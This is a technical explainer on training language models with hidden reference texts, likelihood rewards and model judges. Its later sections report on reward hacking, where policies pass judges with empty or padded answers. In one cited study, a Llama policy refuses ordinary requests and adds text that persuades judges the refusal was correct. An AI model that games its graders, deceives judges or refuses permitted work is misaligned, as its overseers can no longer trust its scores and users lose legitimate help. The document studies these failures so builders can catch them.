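For a long answer, the product of the token probabilities is too small to use, even if no single token is unlikely. If an answer has 500 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, but it can easily represent the log-probability, which is 500 × ln 0.5, or about −347.

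Suppose better reasoning raises the probability of every token to 0.51. The log-probability rises by 10, to −337. The perplexity falls from 2.00 to 1.96, which would earn a reward of 0.9 under VR-CLI. The raw probability becomes about 20,000 times larger, but it is still only 6 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which could rescale such numbers if the computer kept enough precision, but the best rollout in a group would usually be so far ahead that the others would all be scored as failures.

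Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, tested these rewards side by side on 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models. They used two sets of mathematics problems with short answers and two sets with long ones, mathematical proofs and replies to general instructions. On the long answers, they measured how well the model predicted the reference text. These are some of the results for Qwen:

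| Training | Short answers correct (MATH) | Perplexity on proofs | Tokens of reasoning before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 3.27 | 226 |
| Reward for an exact match | 55.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 56.5% | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average probability, similar to RLPR | 57.4% | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 2.77 | 5 |
| Imitating the answers, without reasoning | 18.3% | 2.77 | 5 |

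On short answers, all the rewards worked about equally well when the model gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers, training with the log-probability reward gave 44.2% correct, compared with 55.4% for exact match. Like RLP's reward, log-probability discourages overconfidence, so the model spreads its probability over more alternatives and its sampled answers are wrong more often.

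On proofs, the model learned nothing from the raw-probability reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The log-probability and average-probability rewards improved its predictions, but only to the level of plain imitation, and the written reasoning almost disappeared. The five tokens that remained under log-probability were formatting. Across both models and both sets of long answers, log-probability training left 5 to 17 tokens of reasoning. With short answers, the reasoning also shrank at first but then grew back to several hundred tokens.

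### Where the reasoning went

Part of the explanation is that the untrained models predicted the reference answer better after short reasoning than after long reasoning, so shorter reasoning earned more reward from the start. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalising short reasoning or keeping the policy closer to the original model. Both methods kept the reasoning longer but made the predictions worse. They also tried training the model to write answers after its reasoning before reinforcement learning began, which kept the length stable but gave no advantage over imitation.

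They suggest that long reasoning may take longer to train, or that a model can do the necessary reasoning internally as it writes a long answer. JEPO, a related method, did eventually beat imitation on long answers, after roughly ten times as much training.

The plans in next-chapter prediction didn't shrink in this way, and the reasoning averaged 777 words before training and 796 after. The reward design may explain this. Under a log-probability reward, the update also trains the model to produce the reference answer directly, so the model can improve without reasoning. VR-CLI keeps the generator frozen, so the policy can earn a reward only through its plan. An empty plan earns 0, the same as a harmful one, so cutting a bad plan short gains nothing. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but a builder who wants to train reasoning on long texts has good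 reason to start with a frozen generator.

### Searching for a plan that fits a finished text

A builder can also use likelihood without reinforcement learning, by searching for good reasoning in advance and training a model to imitate it. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) describe such a method, REER, in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*. It starts with a request and a good text that fulfils it, such as a story from an online writing forum:

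1. A model writes a first version of the thinking that might have led to the text.
2. The model takes one segment of this thinking and writes several replacements for it, with more detail and reflection. It can see the request, the finished text and the rest of the thinking.
3. A program tries each replacement and measures the perplexity of the finished text. It keeps whichever version gives the lowest perplexity, including the original segment, so the perplexity never rises.
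4. The process moves on to other segments until the perplexity reaches a target or the rounds run out.

The researchers produced 20,000 examples in this way and mixed them with reasoning about mathematics, code and science. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to imitate the mixture, then left out parts of the method to see what mattered. Language models graded the results:

| Training | Very long texts | Academic and engineering writing | Literature and arts |
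|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91.3 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| First version of the thinking, without the search | 83.2 | 66.7 | 65.7 |
| No prompting for phrases such as "hmm" and "wait" | 87.0 | 71.7 | 62.0 |
| None of the 20,000 examples | 82.9 | 63.4 | 57.7 |

The search helped in all three categories, so perplexity seems to pick out better thinking. For literature, the reflective phrases helped more than the search did, by 8.5 points compared with 4.9. The full method came close to GPT-4o in some categories but trailed it in literature, where GPT-4o scored 77.9. Models made all of these judgements, and the comparison would be more convincing with human readers.

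REER's plans are after-the-fact explanations, revised by a model that can see the finished text. The model is instructed not to copy, but the search rewards any detail that leaks into the plan. This does less harm than in reinforcement learning, because the trained model can still learn to decide details before it starts writing. Some of the texts are classics from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. If the model has memorised a classic, it will predict the text well whatever the plan contains, which gives the search little basis for choosing between plans.

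### Quoting the target

A likelihood reward does not distinguish a plan from a piece of the hidden text. Suppose a chapter has 2,500 tokens and a perplexity of 20, or an average log-probability of about −3.0 per token. If the plan quotes one 20-token sentence from the chapter, and the generator then predicts each of that sentence's tokens with a log-probability of −0.1, the chapter's total log-probability rises by about 58, or 0.023 per token. Its perplexity falls by 2.3%, which is enough for full reward under VR-CLI's thresholds.

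The policy isn't given the chapter, so it can quote the chapter only if it has memorised the book or if the story information repeats the author's wording. Using recent books makes memorisation less likely, and summarising the story in someone else's words makes repeated wording less likely. A builder can also search each plan for long runs of words that appear in the hidden text but not in the input, and give a reward of 0 to any plan that contains one.

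### Playing safe

Rewarding likelihood also encourages cautious plans. Suppose the policy is considering a plot twist that has a 30% chance of being the one the author used. Including the twist improves perplexity by 5% if it is right and worsens it by 2% if it is wrong, for an average improvement of 0.1%. A vague plan would do better, with a reliable improvement of 0.5%. The vague plan also does better under VR-CLI's thresholds, with a reward of 0.5 compared with an average of 0.3 for the twist. Training this way therefore encourages the policy to avoid surprises that readers might enjoy. The synopsis reduces this pressure by revealing the main events, which is an argument for including it despite the information it gives away.

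A fixed hidden text does prevent a more severe kind of blandness, because the policy can't change the author's chapter to make it more predictable. A reward based on the probability a model assigns to the policy's own writing would favour stock phrases and familiar plots, a tendency called triviality bias. Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward, which scores open-ended writing without a hidden target, needs an explicit correction for this bias.

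## Scoring a good answer that differs from the hidden one

The author's next chapter is only one of many that could have followed, and the same is true of much shorter texts. Suppose a textbook has just described how solid copper hydroxide forms, and the policy has to predict what comes next. In the textbook, it is the addition of more ammonia. The policy makes eight attempts, five of them sound:

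| Prediction | Sound chemistry? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| More ammonia dissolves the solid and turns the liquid dark blue | Yes | 1 | +2.65 |
| Acid dissolves the solid and gives a blue solution | Yes | 0 | −0.38 |
| Heating turns the solid into black copper oxide | Yes | 0 | −0.38 |
| Filtering removes the solid and leaves an almost colourless liquid | Yes | 0 | −0.38 |
| The same test on an iron(III) salt gives a red-brown solid | Yes | 0 | −0.38 |
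| Three errors, such as ammonia turning the solid into copper metal | No | 0 | −0.38 each |

Training discourages the four other sound predictions exactly as much as it discourages the three errors. A judge that accepts paraphrases doesn't help, and neither does RLPT's looser comparison with several sentences of the source, because this textbook never describes heating the solid or adding acid.

### When the errors cancel out

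One unfair group does little harm if the policy trains on many textbooks. Other authors will heat the solid or add acid, so those predictions sometimes earn the reward, while the errors never do. Suppose the policy keeps making the same eight predictions and each author picks one of the five sound ones. The average advantages depend on how much the authors vary:

| Prediction | Authors pick all five equally often | Authors pick ammonia 60% of the time and the others 10% each |
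|---|---|---|
| More ammonia | +0.23 | +1.44 |
| Each of the other sound predictions | +0.23 | −0.08 |
| Each error | −0.38 | −0.38 |

In the first case the unfairness cancels out and training favours all sound chemistry, but in the second, training discourages sound chemistry that most authors don't use. With one match in a group of eight, a prediction gains on average only if authors choose it more than one time in eight. This threshold rises during training, because as the policy predicts ammonia more often, the group's average reward goes up and rarer predictions need to exceed a higher average. With enough training, the policy always predicts what the typical author would write.

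Large collections can therefore teach a policy to avoid errors, though with some loss of variety. The cancelling fails when a choice occurs in only one document, as with the plot of a novel, especially if the policy trains on that document several times. It also fails for answers better than what authors usually write, since no document supplies the missing reward. VR-CLI scores a plan instead of comparing two chapters, but the plan still has to suit the chapter the author wrote.

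Researchers have proposed several remedies, some of which stay close to the hidden text while others hardly use it.

### Partial credit for answers that go with the reference

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, give an answer credit if the reasoning that leads to it would also tend to lead to the reference. The policy writes several lines of reasoning $s_j$, each ending in an answer. For an answer $a$ and a reference $a^*$, the reward is

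$$\text{CER}(a) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)\,\pi(a^* \mid s_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)}$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s_j)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $a$ after reasoning $s_j$. The formula averages the probability of the reference over all lines of reasoning, giving more weight to those that make $a$ likely.

Suppose the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". Half the time, the policy reasons that it isn't, and it then writes "No" 40% of the time and "It is not deterministic" 60% of the time. The other half of the time, it reasons that it is and answers "Yes". Both correct answers get a reward of 0.4, because they come from reasoning that produces "No" 40% of the time. "Yes" gets 0. Exact-match scoring would give "No" a reward of 1 and the longer correct answer 0.

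The average reward in this example is 0.2 under either rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that the two averages are always equal, so their reward only moves credit from exact matches to paraphrases.

The paper's example with this question has 16 answers in ten different wordings, only two of which are a plain "No". All 16 got some reward. In another example, the policy had to count the multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in 3. The correct answer, 14, got a reward of 0.752, while 13 got 0.313 and 94 got almost nothing. The researchers attribute the reward for 13 to its being numerically close to 14. A more likely reason is that similar reasoning leads to both numbers. In either case, a third of the full reward seems generous for a wrong answer.

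They trained two models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. These are the average scores on six tests:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Handwritten rules | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Separate verifier model | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| Average of this reward and the rules | 49.0 | 52.5 |

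The new reward beat the separate verifier model by 1.0 and 0.5 points, though the smaller model's training took 67.4 hours instead of 57.5. All six tests have known answers, so we can learn little about writing from these results. The method mainly helps with different wordings of the same answer. In the textbook example, reasoning that leads to heating the solid may almost never lead to adding ammonia, in which case the prediction about heating still gets almost no reward.

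### A small bonus for departing from the reference

RLPR rewards reasoning that makes the reference answer probable, regardless of what answer the policy then writes. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *DARL* that this still ties the policy too closely to one wording, and they add a bonus that depends on the answer the policy writes.

Let $r^*$ be the average token probability of the reference after the policy's reasoning, and $r$ the same average for the answer that the policy actually wrote. The gap between them is $\Delta = \max(r^* - r,\, 0)$. With the default settings, the reward is

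$$R = 0.99\,r^* + 0.01\,\Delta \quad \text{if } \Delta \le r^*/10$$

and just $0.99\,r^*$ if the gap is larger. If $r^*$ is 0.80, the gap can be at most 0.08. An answer with an average of 0.74 earns a bonus of 0.0006, while answers with averages of 0.60 or 0.85 earn none. The limit widens as the policy becomes more confident of the reference. The idea is that if the same reasoning makes both answers probable, both are probably right.

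But neither probability measures meaning. A wrong answer also gets the bonus if the policy assigns it a slightly lower probability than the reference, and a good answer gets no bonus if the policy assigns it a higher one.

On WritingBench, a test of writing scored by a judge model, training with this bonus gave better results than RLPR:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
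| None | 38.3 | 66.3 |
| RLPR | 67.5 | 53.5 |
| DARL | 70.9 | 71.6 |

Training with RLPR lowered Llama's writing score by 12.8 points, which suggests that rewarding only one reference answer can do substantial harm. Training with DARL raised the score 5.3 points above the original model's. Both methods used general reasoning questions, so neither trained the model directly on writing.

These gains are surprisingly large for a bonus that is never more than about a thousandth of the main reward. The bonus can affect training noticeably only when all the rollouts in a group make the reference about equally probable, because GRPO then magnifies small differences. Raising the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.10 lowered Qwen's writing score from 70.9 to 68.3.

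Huang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 reword the reference answers and found that DARL's model gave these rewordings a higher probability than RLPR's did. This is direct evidence of more flexible wording, but again not of different ideas.

### Many small questions in place of one text

A verifier can check whether the policy's text contains certain facts instead of comparing two long texts. A good explanation of the copper sulfate experiment should let a reader answer questions such as "Does the hydroxide come from ammonia reacting with water?" Two explanations can both pass even if their wording, order and examples differ.

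ProxyReward, the method that Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *From General to Targeted Rewards*, works like this:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 9,271 broad questions in 40 fields, each of which needs a long answer.
2. For each one, it writes about 15 true-or-false questions and their answers. The policy doesn't see these.
3. The policy writes several responses to the broad question.
4. A judge reads each response and answers the small questions from it. The score is the share of its answers that agree with the stored ones.
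5. The researchers pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and train the policy to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

On ProxyQA, a benchmark with questions written by people, this raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 32.4% to 35.1% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 25.0% to 30.1%. Training with a judge that scored general quality lowered their scores to 25.7% and 23.4%. The general judge gave the responses of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model an average of 99%, so its scores barely distinguished between them. But its averages for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models were only 73% and 62%, so overly high scores don't explain why those models also got worse.

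The comparison favours ProxyReward because ProxyQA, like the training reward, scores a text by having a model answer small questions from it. Nobody checked whether people preferred the new texts. A badly organised response could score highly by packing in facts.

The stored answers are also mostly "true". If 14 of 15 are true, a response that persuades the judge to answer "true" every time scores 93%, so the policy gains by making many confident claims. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers from memory, its mistakes become part of the reward. A builder with a hidden document could instead have a model write the questions from that document, so that the answers have a source. A later section covers rubrics drawn from research papers, which follow this approach.

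But questions drawn from a document can still penalize a good answer for differing from the hidden one. If the questions are about what happens when more ammonia is added, a sound continuation about heating the solid fails all of them. The builder has to keep only questions about things that any good answer would include.

### A critic that looks for the expert

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use the hidden text as an example of good work. In their method, RARO, one language model acts as both policy and critic. The policy answers a question. The critic then sees the question with the expert's answer and the policy's, and either tries to pick out the expert's or declares a tie.

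| Critic's decision | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that is less than 55% sure does better by declaring a tie than by guessing. Without this option, a critic facing two equally good answers would have to guess, and the policy's reward would be random. The rewards for a tie are the best of those the researchers tried on mathematics problems. The critic also continues to train on old pairs of answers, so that it can still recognise earlier weaknesses. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the tie option lowered mathematics accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%, and removing the old pairs lowered it to 35.4%.

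Cai and colleagues compared RARO with other ways of using the same expert answers. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5 judging the poems:

| Training | Mathematics, correct | Poetry score, out of 100 | Poems preferred to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 54.0 | 1.2% |
| Imitating the expert answers | 42.3% | 65.4 | 5.9% |
| Reward for making the expert answer likely | 49.3% | 55.4 | 3.9% |
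| RARO | 57.5% | 77.3 | 25.0% |
| Ordinary RLVR with an answer checker | 66.2% | not possible | not possible |

The likelihood reward worked fairly well in mathematics but barely improved the poems. We would expect this from the one-target problem, since good reasoning can lead to a mathematical answer but not to the exact words a particular poet chose. RARO did much better at poetry, though GPT-5 preferred the expert's poem most of the time and no human readers judged the poems. In mathematics, RARO trailed the answer checker by 8.7 points, so a builder who has a reliable checker should use it.

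The new weakness is that the critic is rewarded for identifying the expert's work by any feature, including ones unrelated to quality. If the experts write shorter lines, use older spellings or make occasional typing errors, the critic can learn those signs, and the policy then earns more by copying them. Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem when one author writes the answer and another writes the distractors. The policy also isn't rewarded specifically for surpassing the expert, because a critic that can tell which poem is the expert's should pick it even when the policy's is better.

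### A game with a hidden player

A builder can also drop the reference text and instead hide a fact about how the answers were produced. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SpyRL, a method in which five copies of a model do the same writing task, but one of them, the spy, gets less information.

For a summary of a government report, the game runs as follows:

1. Four players receive the whole report. The spy receives it with one continuous stretch, 20% of the text, blanked out.
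2. All five write a summary.
3. Each player reads the five summaries and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. A vote for the spy earns 1 and any other vote earns 0. The program that set up the game knows who the spy was, so it can check this exactly.
5. Each writer's reward falls with the number of votes against its summary.

The writers' rewards add up to zero. Suppose the spy gets three votes and two of the four ordinary players get one each, so the ordinary players average half a vote. With both of the method's weights set to 1, the spy's reward is −(3 − 0.5) = −2.5. The ordinary players share the 2.5 equally, at 0.625 each, and then each is adjusted by how far their own votes are from the average. The two with one vote lose 0.5 and end up with 0.125, while the two with none gain 0.5 and end up with 1.125.

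Because the spy usually does worse, the method then subtracts a running average for each role, so a spy benefits from doing better than spies usually do. A 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven reasoning tests rose from 41.4 to 50.4 with this correction and fell to 37.5 without it.

After training on government reports, Qwen3-4B's ROUGE-L score for summaries of such reports rose from 30.2 to 36.7, and GPT-4o preferred SpyRL's summaries to the original model's 74.6% of the time. For creative writing, ten doctoral students ranked responses to 400 prompts without knowing which model wrote them, and GPT-4o made further comparisons. These are SpyRL's overall win rates on two sets of prompts:

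| Compared with | Judge | WritingPrompts | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | People | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Absolute Zero, a self-play method for checkable tasks | People | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Training on a rubric scored by Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4o | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Training on a rubric scored by GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.2% |

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a judge to apply. SpyRL roughly tied with the GPT-4o rubric, doing slightly worse on coherence and consistency and slightly better on novelty and emotion. It also saved about $900 in judging costs. The GPT-4o rubric may have had an advantage, since GPT-4o was the judge in both training and testing. The human rankings are better evidence than most methods in this section have.

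Only the votes can be fully verified, though Wang and colleagues describe the reward as verifiable. A program can check whether a voter found the spy but not whether a summary deserved the votes it got, so in practice the writers' rewards come from five model judges. The researchers did find, in 100 games for each kind of writing, that texts with more votes tended to get worse quality rankings from GPT-4o.

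The paper is also unclear about how much of the prompt the spy sees in the story-writing game. According to the main text, the spy is missing 20% of the prompt, but the printed instructions tell the players that the spy received no prompt. If the spy has no prompt, the voters could look for the story that ignores it, which would reward following instructions more than writing well.

The game also puts some pressure on writers to conform. If four summaries mention the same budget figure and a fifth sensibly leaves it out, the fifth looks like the spy's. An unusual story could attract votes for the same reason. Reassuringly, people ranked SpyRL's stories above the untrained model's for novelty at least 80% of the time.

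### Guessing an abstract from its score

Counting shared words gives partial credit with much less work. But the model can learn something about the hidden text from the graded score it gets on each try. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) shows in an experiment how much a model can gain from this information.

The experiment used 30 research papers that appeared after GPT-4.1 mini's training cutoff. The model was given only a paper's title and had to write the abstract. Its score was ROUGE-recall, the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The model was then given its earlier attempts and their scores and tried again, with no change to its weights.

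| Method | ROUGE-recall |
|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 separate attempts | 0.44 |
| Revision using the model's own criticism (Self-Refine) | 0.45 |
| Revision using written reflections (Reflexion) | 0.46 |
| Up to 200 attempts with all earlier scores in view | 0.59 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the model learned from the reward and wasn't just searching through what it already knew. The comparison with 1,024 separate attempts supports this, because luck alone did much worse. But the model may have mostly learned the wording of one abstract. Suppose the real abstract has 200 words and the score counts single words. Adding a word that appears in the abstract raises the score by 0.005, and adding any other word leaves it unchanged. By trying words and keeping those that raise the score, a model can find the right ones without understanding the paper.

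Length may also explain part of the increase. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so lengthening an abstract can raise its score but not lower it, and the researchers mention no limit on length. They also used the same score for the feedback and the final measure. A better test of learning would be to let the model practise on 29 papers and then see whether its first attempt at the thirtieth had improved.

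The same leak can occur in reinforcement learning if a policy trains on one document many times with a finely graded score. An all-or-nothing match reveals much less per attempt, but it gives the policy less to learn from.

### Which targets are suitable for matching

A hidden text works as an answer key only if the visible part of the task nearly determines it. How nearly depends on what is hidden:

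| Hidden target | What the task determines | Suitable scoring |
|---|---|---|
| A number, name or formula | Nearly everything except notation | A match that accepts equivalent forms |
| A missing step between two visible steps | Usually the content, though authors divide steps differently | Multiple choice, or a judge with the reference |
| The repair of a bug | What the program does, but not the code | Tests |
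| An explanation of a known result | The main facts, but not their order or wording | A judge of meaning, or small questions about the facts |
| A summary | The most important points, but not every detail | Small questions about those points, or a game like SpyRL |
| The next step in a textbook | Sometimes very little | Matching only with many authors who make different choices |
| A chapter, a poem or a research plan | Hardly anything | A rubric, a comparison with expert work, or the likelihood of the hidden text given a plan |

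Extra context, such as a synopsis or the text after a gap, can move a target up the table, but it leaves the policy less to work out.

A builder who is unsure whether matching against the hidden answer is safe can test the verifier on a second expert's answer before training. Two textbooks often explain the same reaction, so the builder can hide one explanation and submit the other as if the policy had written it. If the verifier accepts most such answers, matching is probably safe. If it rejects most of them, it will also reject most of the policy's good answers. The builder can run the same test on stories from writing forums, where many people reply to the same prompt.

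## Checking for exploited scoring before and during training

Verifiers also make the opposite mistake and accept bad answers. Once the verifier accepts a bad answer from one rollout, training makes similar answers more common. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It can happen even when the verifier has the right answer as a withheld target, because a language model can make mistakes when comparing the policy's answer with that target.

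### Judges that overrule the target

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges use the reference answer. They replaced the correct references in four sets of questions with wrong ones and had thirteen judges grade answers against the new references. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that matched the new reference. When the false reference was something the judge already believed, its accuracy hardly changed, so the judges were partly grading from memory.

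Most targets agree with what the judge learned in training. The exceptions include news from after the judge's training cutoff and facts that a builder has changed to defeat memorisation. In those tasks, a judge may reject the right answer because it contradicts an older one. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak judges may pass wrong responses that are excessively long, even when given the correct answer.

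### Training reward and an independent score

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how such mistakes affect training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with several verifiers, all of which had the correct answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded responses to 1,000 training problems, but its grades were not used in training.

The simplest verifier used handwritten rules, which almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average. The researchers therefore tried having a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model recheck the rejected answers. Fine-tuning this judge for grading raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62% and made the answers it accepted more likely to be correct.

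| Verifier | Best average on six mathematics tests | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 55.0 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then the original small judge | 57.3 | Stayed close |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned small judge | 55.6 | Split after about 450 iterations |

The fine-tuned judge was better at grading a fixed set of answers but worse as a source of reward. The policy learned to produce answers with almost no content, which the judge accepted, and the training reward rose sharply while the grades from GPT-4o fell steeply.

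Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers with thirteen kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The original small judge accepted several kinds more than 20% of the time, although it had caused no visible trouble in training, possibly because the policy had not found its weaknesses. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted the main kinds about 1% of the time or less. When the researchers trained with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades.

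### Weak and strong judges with the same criteria

Judges often use a rubric to grade longer answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using criteria that a language model pipeline generated from reference responses. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses for comparison.

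Every 25 iterations, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Wrong acceptances made up only 10% of GPT-4o-mini's judgements on the untrained model's medical responses. An error rate measured on ordinary responses is a poor guide to what happens in training, because training favours the cases where the judge is too lenient. The judge typically credited a two-part criterion when the response covered only one part, or inferred a claim the response never made. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

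A good judge can't make up for missing criteria. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and training made the responses longer, with more false claims. Criteria drawn from a hidden document are likely to have the same bias, since the document contains the facts a good answer should include but not the errors it should avoid.

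### Policies that win by deceiving judges

The comparison score can be wrong too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Only some of the smaller judges reasoned before scoring. The researchers then used the smaller judges to train three policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

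Policies trained with judges that didn't reason, even judges with 14 billion parameters, earned near-perfect rewards in training while their gold-standard scores eventually fell. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising, but the Llama policy's scores were misleading. In the more than 100 responses the researchers inspected, it consistently declined ordinary requests and added text designed to persuade a judge that declining was correct.

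The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a second judge from the same developer, OpenAI. On the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, which GPT-4.1 judged, this policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. None of these judges had a withheld target, which would have exposed a refusal immediately in a short-answer task. A second judge is not an independent check if the same text can exploit both.

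When a problem has one correct answer, a judge accepts fewer wrong answers if it first works out its own. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge without a reference answer passed 94% of a policy's answers to school mathematics problems, though only 20% were right. Three judges from different model families who had to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the policy had learned to produce. When a judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, its rate of wrong acceptances fell from 71.9% to 1.2%.

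### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for this kind of failure. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, which is also the average reward, and let $q$ be the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of rollouts that are correct is $p(1-q)$. With dots for rates of change, correctness falls while reward rises when

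$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. The left side is the correctness lost because more of the accepted answers are wrong.

Suppose the verifier accepts 500 of 1,000 rollouts and 20% of those are wrong. After a little more training, it accepts 510:

| | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 500 | 20% | 400 |
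| Later, case A | 510 | 21% | 403 |
| Later, case B | 510 | 22% | 398 |

The gain is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 in both cases. The loss is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 in case A and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.010 in case B, so only case B meets the condition.

The average reward is 0.51 in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, even a complete record of the prompts, responses and rewards can't show whether any accepted answers are wrong, because the verifier gives them the same reward as correct ones. The builder needs some information about correctness from outside the verifier.

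Checking only some of the accepted answers may be enough to keep a model from exploiting a flawed verifier. Researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% were correct. They had taught the model the shortcut beforehand and put a hint for it in every prompt, so the collapse under ordinary GRPO was unusually severe.

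### Verifiers broken on purpose

Most studies have to estimate true quality with another model. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can calculate it. A model explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and names the features of the request that decided the outcome. Because only 124,416 requests are possible, the program can work out exactly which features were decisive.

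The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against verifiers that they had degraded in different ways, while the exact verifier scored every rollout. The model's exact score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table has two scores, they come from separate runs:

| Verifier used in training | Exact score afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | Improved |
| Ignores irrelevant features in the explanation | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
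| Checks only "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | Almost nothing to learn from |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted signal |
| Has one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | Little or no harm |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | Little or no harm |

The model learned to list eight features when three had decided the case if the verifier ignored irrelevant features. The score from that verifier reached 0.940 in the first run. The verifier that checked only the decision gave every rollout in a group the same reward in 137 of 150 steps.

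A check before training gave some warning. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. The rate was 20.8% for the verifier that ignored padding and 50.4%, about chance, for the one that checked only the decision. Verifiers that scored explanations too generously also did more damage than ones that scored them too harshly. In ten further runs with different software and models, the verifier that ignored padding always did worse than the exact one, clearly so in seven. But the loss was 0.017 to 0.096, less than half the loss in the first experiment. A builder can use the check to help choose between verifiers, but not to predict how much damage a bad one will do.

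### Random errors and repeated ones

Some researchers think verifier errors are fairly harmless. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) added random errors to the verdicts on programming tasks. The best score during training was 0.892 with false positive and false negative rates of 5% each, and 0.869 with rates of 30% each. Even at 50% each, when the verdicts are random, the best score was 0.781, so verifier errors could not lower this model's score by much.

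Random scoring errors partly cancel out because they don't consistently favor any particular answer, but a wrong answer key rewards the same mistake every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained on data with wrong answers did clearly worse than models trained on clean data, and five newer algorithms did no better than GRPO at handling the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that repeated errors can slow training, halt it or ruin it, and that the overall error rate doesn't predict which will happen.

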